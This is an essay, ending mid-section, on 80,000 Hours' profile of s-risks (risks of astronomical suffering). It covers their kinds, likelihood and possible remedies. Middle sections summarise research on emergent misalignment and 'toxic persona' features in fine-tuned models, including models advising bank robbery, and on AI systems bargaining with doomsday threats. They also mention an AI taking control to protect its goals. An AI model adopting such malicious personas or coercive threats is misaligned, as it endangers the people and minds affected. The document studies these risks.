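# The 80,000 Hours problem profile on s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering)

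## What the profile is and how 80,000 Hours compares problems

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Most writing about s-risks comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where effort does the most good. 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's *‘S-risks’*, an introduction of about 1,200 words, online on 16 September 2022. Hilton thought the problem might be very important and estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on it, but he recommended the work only to some readers.

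The publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a not-for-profit company in England named after the approximate number of hours in a career. 80,000 Hours (2026) states its mission as helping people into careers that do a lot of good, and it charges nothing for its research and support. It offers one-to-one advice and runs a podcast, a job board and a large library of articles. Its staff consider themselves part of effective altruism, though they write for a wider public.

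Two of 80,000 Hours' moral premises matter for s-risks. The first is that welfare matters wherever it occurs and in whatever kind of being. Animals therefore count, and so would digital minds, which are computer-based systems that have, or might have, experiences that matter morally. The second is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority of our time. Someone who rejects both premises will have little reason to accept the case for working on s-risks, since most of the victims would live far in the future and many would not be human.

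Longtermism has led the organisation towards existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), risks from artificial intelligence have topped its list since 2016. At first, the main worry was misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

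The staff write a "problem profile" for each problem on the list, explaining how pressing they think it is, why, and how a career could help. Hilton wrote several of these as a research analyst. According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, he had earlier been a policy adviser in the British Cabinet Office, Treasury and Department for International Trade, and has master's degrees in economics and theoretical physics. He had not specialised in s-risk research, and the profile reads as a generalist's survey of other people's work.

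### What one more person can achieve

80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it looks for the problems where "an additional person" can do the most, given how society already allocates its effort. These are not necessarily the worst problems, because governments, charities and companies have already spent a great deal on some problems and almost nothing on others.

The staff break that quantity into three factors. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which builds on a method from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the factors have these definitions:

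- **Scale:** how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem.
- **Solvability**, or tractability: what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of direct effort would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** how many people or dollars already go towards the problem.

They fit together as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

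The last term explains why a small field can be attractive. One recruit to a field of 50 people adds 2% to its workforce, while one recruit to a field of 10,000 adds 0.01%. If the two problems are equally large and solvable, the recruit to the small field does 200 times as much good.

This assumes diminishing returns: people take the best opportunities first, so those who join later find less to do. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, for example, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, which leaves less for a new donor. The assumption is weakest for very small fields. 80,000 Hours allows, in a note to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. S-risk research falls in that range by Hilton's estimate, so it is unclear whether the fifty-first person achieves more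 or less than the fiftieth, and the factor of 200 is at best a rough guide.

Neglect alone is weak evidence that a problem is worth working on. Almost two thirds of global ill health results in some way from ageing, yet few institutes work on the underlying causes of ageing. One reason is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve. A neglected problem is promising only if others have passed it over for bad reasons, such as indifference to the victims.

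For a time the organisation turned the three factors into scores. It used a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference, which let it add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness and a field with 10 gets 10, which would put a field of 50 at about 8.6. Hilton gave s-risks no such score. The staff treated a gap of four or more points between two problems as reasonable grounds for preferring one, and a gap of three or less as a close call.

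S-risks would be awkward to score for scale. Under the rubric, cutting the risk of extinction by 10% earns 16 points, cutting it by 1% earns 14, and smaller cuts earn fewer. The alternative measure is "increase in the expected value of the future". Work on s-risks does not necessarily make extinction less likely, so it would have to be scored on the alternative measure. This would require estimating the probability of terrible futures and judging how bad they are compared with good ones.

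### Two definitions of an s-risk

80,000 Hours has used the term "s-risk" in two senses. In 2020 it posted a list of further problems on the Effective Altruism Forum, combining suggestions from six advisers with its staff's own ideas. The staff put s-risks under "Potential highest priorities", a heading for issues that might rival their top problems but that they had not investigated enough to know. The two-sentence entry defined an s-risk as "a risk of an outcome much worse than extinction".

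The 2022 profile uses the definition that opens this section, in Hilton's words "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far". The 2020 wording compares a future with an empty one, while the 2022 wording compares future suffering with past suffering and leaves out happiness.

Suppose a civilisation spreads to thousands of star systems and lasts for millions of years. Nearly everyone in it lives well, but people still fall ill, grieve and have accidents. If all the suffering in Earth's history counts as one unit, this civilisation contains 100 units of suffering and 10,000 equally weighty units of happiness. It meets the 2022 definition because it contains far more suffering than Earth's history. It doesn't meet the 2020 definition, because few people would wish that humanity had died out instead. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering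 might disagree, so the 2020 definition depends on a moral view about how to weigh happiness against suffering.

Conversely, a brutal dictatorship confined to one planet might be worse than extinction for everyone under it, yet involve less suffering than animals and people have undergone over the whole history of life. Hilton mentions a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as one possible outcome worse than extinction, but says s-risk researchers often have something worse in mind.

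Existential risk overlaps with both senses. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* counts the "lock-in of a worse future" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. A permanent future of misery would therefore be both a realised s-risk and an existential catastrophe, but the vast and mostly happy civilisation would not be an existential catastrophe.

Hilton writes that the likelihood of s-risks depends largely on how they are defined. He guesses that they are much less likely than human extinction, but this guess applies only to outcomes worse than extinction. The framework article warns that results will mislead unless every factor is assessed for the same problem. Here, combining the high probability of the wide definition with the severity of the narrow one would make the case look far stronger than it is under either.

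### The argument and the verdict

80,000 Hours begins its profile by noting that longtermists work on pandemics and AI mainly because these might end humanity or permanently curtail its potential, and that this work puts no special emphasis on preventing extreme suffering. S-risk research tries to fill that gap.

Hilton then argues that AI, better surveillance and new weapons may concentrate power in the hands of those who control them, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship. If such a regime settled space, the number of its victims could grow enormously. If animals and digital minds count too, he writes, the possible suffering "seems astronomical", and humanity's present treatment of animals gives little reason to expect better care for digital minds, which are even less familiar to us. He then admits that nobody knows how likely s-risks are, and divides them into agential, incidental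 and natural kinds, following the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group.

Hilton next gives reasons why s-risks might be more or less likely, without combining them into an overall estimate. Two are reassuring: people may have strong incentives to prevent s-risks, and agents in general seek happiness and avoid suffering. But technological progress will probably continue and take humanity into space, more advanced technology increases what a malicious actor could do, and factory farming, slavery and the suffering of wild animals are precedents.

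He says people can work on the safety of particular technologies or on broad goals such as international cooperation, but most current effort goes into research and building the field because so little is known. He urges newcomers to understand the area well before they try to achieve anything substantive. He warns that only some of the AI safety work that 80,000 Hours recommends for other reasons seems directly relevant to s-risks.

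The profile rates work on s-risks as "Sometimes recommended". Hilton explains that this work may be one of the most effective ways to make the distant future better, but that 80,000 Hours had found fewer promising openings in it than in its top problems. The rating reflects the available opportunities as well as the problem's importance. Someone with an unusual aptitude for the research might still do more good there than in a higher-ranked field, because 80,000 Hours holds that a better-fitting opportunity can multiply a person's impact a hundredfold.

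A second label gives the profile's depth as "Exploratory". By contrast, Hilton introduced his profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, as the organisation's longest and most in-depth. That profile gives a 90% confidence interval of around 100 to around 1,500 for the number of people working on the problem. For s-risks, he gives an upper limit of 50 and doesn't explain how he reached it.

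The profile also has no numerical scores, probability or estimate of cost-effectiveness. The scores are missing because of a general change in practice. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the older system, which gave each of ten problems a total score and a label, either "recommended" or "sometimes recommended". The s-risk profile keeps only the label. Arden Koehler, then the website's director, explained the change in a reply to the forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Koehler wrote that staff had not based their views on the rough calculations, and that the figures gave "a misleading sense of precision". Staff and outside advisers give their opinions, and one person uses judgement to combine them.

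That explains the missing scores better than the missing probability. In forum comments, Hilton put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 10,000. For s-risks, he says only that the probability is "much lower" than that of extinction, so readers can't tell whether he means a tenth as likely or a millionth.

The text appears to have changed little since 2022. The summary on the page in October 2025 has the same wording as the one published with Hilton's audio version on the day of publication, including the figure of fewer than 50 people, which was by then three years old. The 80,000 Hours website index lists the profile as last modified on 2 February 2026. Twenty other problem profiles have the same date, which suggests a site-wide edit rather than a fresh look at s-risks, though the date alone cannot rule out a change of wording. The problem's place on the list did change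 in 2025, when the organisation named it among its "emerging priorities".

Hilton presents no original research, and his reading list shows where the ideas came from. It includes Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of astronomical future suffering* and a talk Max Daniel gave at a conference in Boston in 2017. The talk's title describes s-risks as "the worst existential risks", which suggests the narrower of the two senses. The list also includes an introduction, a typology of s-risks, and the book *Avoiding the Worst*, all by Tobias Baumann.

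## How such suffering could arise and what can be done about it

Hilton took his three kinds of s-risk from Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which sorts scenarios by cause: someone wants the suffering, someone causes it while pursuing another aim, or it happens without any agent causing it. Baumann offered the scenarios as informed guesses. He warned that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, because we may foresee the future as poorly as medieval scholars foresaw the atomic bomb.

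### Three kinds of s-risk

An incidental s-risk arises when someone reaches a goal efficiently by a method that causes suffering as a side effect, and they either don't care or won't switch to a kinder but less efficient method. The main precedent is factory farming, where miserable conditions make meat cheap. Producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020, according to the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies worst-case risks from AI.

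Baumann's definition of an s-risk requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so even factory farming doesn't qualify. A future economy that ran on digital minds could reach that scale. Its owners could copy workers like any other software, and settling space would give them far more energy and material to run the copies on. If the owners' values also became locked in, no later generation could correct the mistake. This s-risk is unlikely by default if engineers can easily build minds that do the same work without suffering. Otherwise, avoiding it depends on someone caring enough to bear the cost of preventing the suffering.

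Hilton and Baumann also mention suffering caused in the pursuit of knowledge or entertainment. People have already caused such suffering through animal testing and gladiator fights, and could do so in the future by simulating conscious beings.

Agential s-risks come from people or AI systems that cause harm on purpose. They might act out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat in an escalating conflict. Baumann cites dictators such as Hitler and Stalin as precedents, though their regimes were limited in both area and duration. Surveillance and advanced weapons could allow such a regime to last indefinitely, and space settlement could allow it to spread beyond Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at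 gaining power.

The line between these two kinds is blurred. Hilton counts indifference to other groups as an agential cause, whereas Baumann treats indifference as incidental. Hilton cites slavery as a precedent without classifying it. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls it incidental, apart from corporal punishment, because slaveholders mostly wanted labour and gave no weight to their victims. The classification affects the remedy, because greater moral concern for the victims would help against indifference but do little to stop a sadist or a blackmailer.

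Natural s-risks involve no agent. Wild animals, which are the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, suffer from hunger, disease and predation. The same suffering on many planets would be a natural s-risk. Baumann finds this kind less worrying than the others, since nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less reassured, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the apparent absence of alien civilisations doesn't show that those planets have no sentient animals. Space travel could let our descendants relieve such suffering, but they could also spread it by seeding other planets with wildlife, which would be an incidental s-risk.

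### Misaligned AI and malicious personas

AI could contribute to s-risks in at least three ways: a misaligned system could outlive humanity, AI systems could come into conflict, and people or AI systems could mistreat digital minds. Hilton mentions all three but doesn't present them as the main pathways. He divides possible responses into narrow interventions, which make a particular technology safer, and broad ones, such as promoting international cooperation.

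The first of these routes appears only in a footnote. Hilton writes that an AI system might cause human extinction and then continue technological progress by itself, in a world that still contained animals or digital minds. In that case, human extinction would not rule out an s-risk. Even without being cruel, the system might run vast numbers of detailed simulations to help it plan, some of them containing minds that suffer.

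Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is the obvious narrow intervention. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it would lower some s-risks and raise others. Success would prevent an indifferent AI from taking control. But a malicious ruler could use an obedient AI, and an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering.

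Nearly aligning an AI could be worse than failing completely. Most goals an AI might acquire have nothing to do with suffering, but a system trained to care about suffering represents it in detail, so a small error could make the system try to cause it. A harmless error of this kind happened at OpenAI, when a bug made a language model produce as much poorly rated text as possible instead of avoiding it. For these reasons, the centre doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

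The Center on Long-Term Risk runs experiments on whether a misaligned AI would be indifferent or malicious. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on "personas", bundles of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that strengthens one trait may bring out the rest. The centre considers personas especially relevant to s-risks because an AI with a spiteful or sadistic persona could produce a future worse than an empty one.

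The main evidence that personas can spread in this way is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers from the centre, discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad advice had the same effect. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

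They then gave every copy 44 test prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors in the training answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

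To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the roughly 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Amplifying the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Retraining on 200 harmless examples was also enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

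*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Even harmless training data can lead to misaligned answers. In a case study listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, an average of 15.9% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it was trained on unpopular tastes in art and music. One such taste, from a later version of the test, was a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

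Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried a simple remedy on that data, as well as on insecure code and examples of cheating at tasks. They told the model in every training example that it was a "malicious, evil assistant", and removed this instruction after training. Misalignment fell substantially in all three cases. They think the instruction already accounts for the apparent malice in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

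The remedy is less complete than the test scores suggest. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models treated this way still gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as to be "a direct, honest assistant". Researchers at the centre have since reduced the problem by training on some safe examples under ordinary instructions.

These experiments show that researchers can produce, detect and partly reverse a malicious persona, but the link to s-risks is looser. Giving advice to rob a bank, for example, counts as misaligned on the OpenAI test but is very different from having a settled wish to make others suffer. The centre has studied whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, though it had not published the results by its 2025 review. In 2026 it decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

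Future AI may also work differently. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) calls its approach "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, could produce traits that don't depend on any persona, or personas too alien for people to understand intuitively.

### Conflict between AI systems

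Hilton says one cause of agential s-risks is "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the parties lose more in total than they gain. He also recommends work on cooperative AI, because systems that seem safe individually may still produce terrible outcomes together. He doesn't explain how such a conflict would unfold.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes one way advanced AI systems could come into conflict. Such systems may be able to make binding commitments, for example by creating a successor that must follow fixed instructions. Suppose two systems each commit a successor to demanding 60% of some resource, and neither can check the other's commitment before making its own. The demands are incompatible, and neither successor can back down. Each system could have promised to give way in such a case, but that promise would have given the other a reason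 to demand more.

S-risks could arise from bargaining if one side threatens to cause suffering to make the other yield, and then carries out the threat. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been under the original approach, whatever its outcome. It doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. A's program always demands a 50% share for its own values. B's program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. For illustration, this outcome could be worth −100 to each side, while a struggle for control without the device would be worth 10 to each.

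Now both sides add a clause to their programs. They make the same demands as before, but if these clash and the other side has the clause too, each proposes a struggle without doomsday devices. The negotiation still fails, but each side now gets 10 instead of −100. The clause doesn't give either side a larger share. If B had demanded only 50%, they would have reached a deal and never used the clause. And if A had refused to adopt the clause, B's original threat would have stood.

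A second version uses a "surrogate goal". Developers make an AI also averse to something harmless, such as someone drawing a certain pattern, and as likely to give in to threats to do it as to threats of real suffering. If the harmless threat is slightly easier to carry out, a blackmailer will prefer it. If the AI then refuses to give in, the blackmailer draws the pattern instead of causing suffering.

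Agents might still reject an arrangement that would benefit all of them. Because the arrangement makes failure less harmful, B may be tempted to demand 95%, much as an insured driver may take more risks. A can guard against this by taking part only if its participation doesn't raise B's demands, but that doesn't protect A from an opponent who refuses the arrangement altogether and bargains harder. The parties may also want different fallback outcomes, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can avoid all three difficulties under certain conditions, one of which is that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Real AI systems may not meet those conditions.

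DiGiovanni also expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. The value of working on them now therefore depends on how likely someone is to rule them out too early. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing whether current models endorse commitments that would close off such options, but DiGiovanni is unsure how well the results will apply to future systems. According to the centre's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), a shortage of researchers is holding this work back.

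Broad interventions could make such conflicts less likely. Hilton suggests that international cooperation would reduce the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, proposes extending laws against extortion to nations and new kinds of agents, and agreeing on rules for space before anyone settles it. He concedes that the rule of law might break down in the extreme situations that matter most.

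### Mistreated digital minds

Hilton uses digital minds to show how large future suffering could be, and he lists simulating conscious beings to gain information among the causes of incidental s-risks. This could happen without an AI escaping human control. People might own the minds, profit from them and doubt that they feel anything.

Alignment would help these minds only if the people in control cared about them. The main response is therefore a broad effort to persuade people to give moral weight to more kinds of beings, which advocates call expanding the moral circle. Political reform could support this effort, because even a minority that cares about powerless beings may win them some protection where institutions encourage compromise.

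The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies two ways expanding the moral circle could backfire. People who value digital minds or animals for their own sake may create far more of them, and some of those lives could be miserable. A larger moral circle would also make a near miss worse, because an AI that had learned to care about more beings could harm more of them if its training went slightly wrong. Baumann adds that aggressive campaigning could provoke a lasting backlash. He would combine the campaign with suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special weight to reducing suffering, so that people worry about the quality of new lives as well as their number.

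Promoting concern for suffering also has risks. Supporters of other values may respond by promoting theirs, so that both sides achieve less. Some people who are persuaded may also take drastic action whose consequences they poorly understand. The centre therefore favours discussing the arguments openly, in a way that people who disagree about the importance of suffering could still welcome.

### Can anyone reduce these risks?

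Nobody can measure the tractability of s-risks in 80,000 Hours' sense, because nobody can observe whether the risk has fallen. Researchers can measure only proxies, such as how often a model gives malicious answers. A method that improves these measures lowers the risk only if it works on much more powerful systems, developers use it, the trait it reduces would otherwise have led to vast suffering, and its side effects don't cancel the benefit. The experiments on personas provide evidence mainly about the first condition, and only from present-day models.

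There is still a reasonable case that the problem is tractable. Preventing the worst outcomes may require less than full alignment. Even if developers can't guarantee that an AI will share human values, they may be able to make it less spiteful or better at avoiding conflict. People also wouldn't need to forecast the distant future in detail. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for "persistent states", conditions that last for a very long time once the world enters them. An AI that gained control and protected its own goals could create one. People today would then only need to influence which state the world enters, though they would have to know which states are more likely to lead to s-risks.

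That knowledge is scarce, and the centre acknowledges in its agenda that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". Narrow interventions affect fewer things, so they have fewer ways to backfire, but they are useless if the researchers have the wrong scenario in mind. Broad interventions cover more scenarios, including some nobody has thought of, but have more side effects. The centre doesn't claim to know which approach is better overall.

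Some of its researchers have published an argument that counts against long-term work in general. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin and colleagues propose that altruists set aside consequences for which they have no idea which action would be best. They conclude that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Anyone who accepts this reasoning would need an unusually predictable way of reducing s-risks to justify working on them.

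The usual reply is to learn more before intervening, as Hilton advises newcomers to do. Baumann sees a strong case for making "capacity building" a main priority, by which he means developing knowledge and a stable, cooperative community so that future people who care about suffering can better prevent it. This is sensible given the danger of backfiring, since a mistaken paper is easier to correct than a mistaken policy. But it delays the benefits, which will arrive only if the knowledge reaches people with influence before any lock-in occurs.

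The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes tools for judging whether an intervention, including the centre's own work on personas and bargaining, would reduce s-risks or make them worse. Much of that research is not public, so outsiders can't check it. The centre also scaled back its community-building after staff left in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it planned a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements, partly to find people it could hire.

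## How likely and how large the risk is

Hilton's estimate of how likely s-risks are depends on the definition. Under the wide definition, he thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, and "potentially" vastly more than Earth has seen so far. Under the narrow one, which covers only outcomes worse than extinction, he guesses that the likelihood is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". He gives this as part of the reason 80,000 Hours concentrates on extinction.

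The first claim is weaker than it looks, because "very likely" applies only to the existence of some suffering, which hardly anyone would dispute. Hilton says only that the amount could be vast. Still, a large enough population would almost automatically contain enough suffering to meet the wide definition of an s-risk.

80,000 Hours sounded more worried in March 2024, when its staff included s-risks among six suggestions in the newsletter *Particularly neglected causes you could work on* and wrote that they did not seem "such a remote possibility" that people could ignore them. This statement is compatible with "very low" because the newsletter uses the wide definition and makes no comparison with extinction. The two could be compatible even under a single definition, since a risk can be much less likely than extinction and still too likely to ignore.

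### Why terrible futures might be unlikely

Hilton's main reassurance is that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, so those who shape the future should tend to make it better. They would also have strong incentives to prevent the worst outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a similar argument and adds that there is no direct empirical evidence for s-risks.

A contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a critique written for a contest, argues that if a powerful AI deliberately optimises the future for something, that future will contain many orders of magnitude more value or disvalue than one in which good and bad arise as by-products. These extremes therefore dominate any estimate of how good the future will be. The contributor finds it very hard to imagine an AI that optimises for disvalue, and so expects the extremes to be mostly good.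 The team had committed to arguing against the value of preventing extinction, but this contributor came to think that preventing it probably has positive value.

One reply is that large-scale suffering rarely requires anyone to want it. Factory farmers want cheap meat, and most governments that go to war have aims other than making the people they bomb suffer. Agents' preference for happiness also gives less reason to expect good lives for those without power, who can do little to act on it. A caged hen tries to avoid pain just as her owner does, but only the owner can change the cage. Digital minds that couldn't refuse work or complain about it would be in the same position as the hen.

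This reply is stronger against the general reassurance than against the argument about extremes. Indifference could cause enormous suffering, but an AI trying to cause suffering would presumably produce far more of it with the same resources. Factory farming is therefore stronger evidence for s-risks in the wide sense than for the very worst outcomes.

In a footnote citing Anthony DiGiovanni, Hilton also replies that disvalue may be simpler to produce than value. A flourishing future might need justice, beauty and other things besides happiness, while extreme suffering is bad on many worldviews whatever else is present. The philosopher Thomas Hurka says that a world of intense but mindless pleasure may be good but is surely not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing.

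Suppose, for illustration, that an excellent future needs five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that all five are met is only about 33%. But this doesn't make terrible futures likely, since most of the failures could be merely disappointing. Someone who thinks happiness is the only good will also reject the premise that an excellent future needs several conditions, because for them value is as simple as disvalue.

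### Daniel's comparison with extinction from AI

Max Daniel, by contrast, argued in his 2017 talk that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". He was speaking for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

He first addressed the feeling that the idea is absurd. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate events without precedent. He asked his audience to consider instead superintelligent AI and artificial sentience (computer systems that can have experiences), two technologies they already had separate reasons to expect. He said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle.

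Daniel agreed that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering. But he thought such malice was only a tiny part of the problem, because suffering could also arise by accident or through conflict. The first sentient AI systems might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone they were suffering. An AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might create worker programs that learn from pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. These scenarios require only technologies that AI safety researchers were already discussing, so Daniel put the burden of proof on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

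Daniel also denied that he was making a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that even a tiny chance of it should determine how we live. Pascal had no good grounds for thinking one kind of hell more probable than another. Daniel thought that scientific theories and general knowledge of the world could be used to roughly estimate how likely different futures are, and that the probability of s-risks might be non-negligible.

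However, two outcomes can require the same technologies without being similarly likely. In the paperclip case, an AI that takes over could cause extinction by using up what people need to live. For an s-risk, its programs must also be sentient, they must suffer, and there must be a vast number of them. To use invented numbers, if each of these three conditions has a one in four chance, given the ones before it, 1 takeover in 64 leads to an s-risk. If each has a three in four chance, 27 in 64 do, or about 42%. Daniel and Hilton could therefore accept the same story and still disagree about how likely s-risks are. S-risks that don't involve a takeover, such as people mistreating digital minds, would add to the total.

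The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as an s-risk. Daniel defined an s-risk as severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. According to a note in the published text, a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness could qualify, and many people would prefer that universe to an empty one. Hilton, however, applies "much lower" only to outcomes worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the successor to Daniel's institute, has moved towards Hilton's view of the extreme cases, saying that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction.

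### What experts expect of digital minds

Expert forecasts now exist for one part of Daniel's argument, artificial sentience. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Participants gave numerical forecasts and explained their reasoning. They counted as digital minds only computer systems that have subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

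The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median probabilities that someone will have created one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

For many of the other questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The median participant expected people to create only 37% of digital minds on purpose, which somewhat supports Daniel's worry about suffering that nobody notices.

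Caviola and Saad also asked whether the combined welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one appeared. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the 52 respondents gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and 20% expected a negative balance. Optimists argued that designers could build minds to enjoy their work, and that happier systems might be more productive and easier to sell. Pessimists pointed to painful training, designers who care only about usefulness, and the lack of legal protection.

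The 20% is the share of participants who chose an answer below neutral, not the probability of an s-risk, and some of them may have had only mild unhappiness in mind. The balance could also be positive even if a large minority of minds were miserable. The forecast stops after ten years, whereas s-risks usually involve much larger populations over much longer periods. Even the billion human equivalents would be only about an eighth of the number of people alive today.

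The sample is another limitation. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who study digital minds or AI, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people take artificial sentience seriously, but it provides little evidence about how often artificial sentience would lead to catastrophe.

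There seems to be no published probability for s-risks, in either sense of the term, based on a survey or a worked-out model. Estimates for extinction are plentiful, and Aird (2020) collected dozens of them in a public database with headings for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, but not for s-risks. Although the database is old, the spread in its estimates shows why "much lower than extinction" is hard to turn into a number. Its estimates of the existential risk from AI range from James Fodor's 0.05% to Buck Shlegeris's 50%, though the two weren't estimating exactly the same thing.

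### How bad an s-risk would have to be

A less likely risk can deserve as much effort as a more likely one if its outcome is bad enough. Suppose, again for illustration only, that extinction has a probability of 10% and an s-risk worse than extinction has a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that the two problems are equally tractable, so that a given effort removes one hundredth of either risk. That effort would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or the probability of the s-risk by 0.001 percentage points. The s-risk would therefore have to be 100 times as bad as extinction for the two efforts to do equal good.

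"Bad" here means the loss compared with the future that would otherwise have happened. If that future is worth V, extinction loses V. An s-risk replaces it with a future worth −S, so the loss is V + S. The efforts are equally valuable when V + S = 100V, or S = 99V.

Neglectedness can lower this threshold. If so few people work on s-risks that the same effort would remove a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the s-risk only has to be ten times as bad as extinction. Whether s-risk research has this advantage is unknown.

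Suppose the good future is entirely happy, and the s-risk involves as many minds, each as miserable as its counterpart would have been happy. For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, S equals V, and the s-risk is only twice as bad as extinction. For it to be 100 times as bad, the suffering would have to be much more intense, involve many more minds, or matter more than happiness. If suffering counts N times as much as happiness, the total loss is (1 + N) × V, which reaches 100V when N is 99.

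All of this assumes that people should weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* rejects that assumption in favour of theories that give extra weight to the worst cases. Under such theories, s-risks could be less likely and still be a priority, but hastening human extinction would sometimes be the right choice.

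### Moral weight and optimism about the future

The N in this example is close to the N-ratio (N for "normative") that David Althaus, then at the Foundational Research Institute, describes in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018). The N-ratio is how much more important someone thinks it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Althaus pairs it with an E-ratio (E for "expected"), which is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. For a utilitarian, the good and the bad are happiness and suffering.

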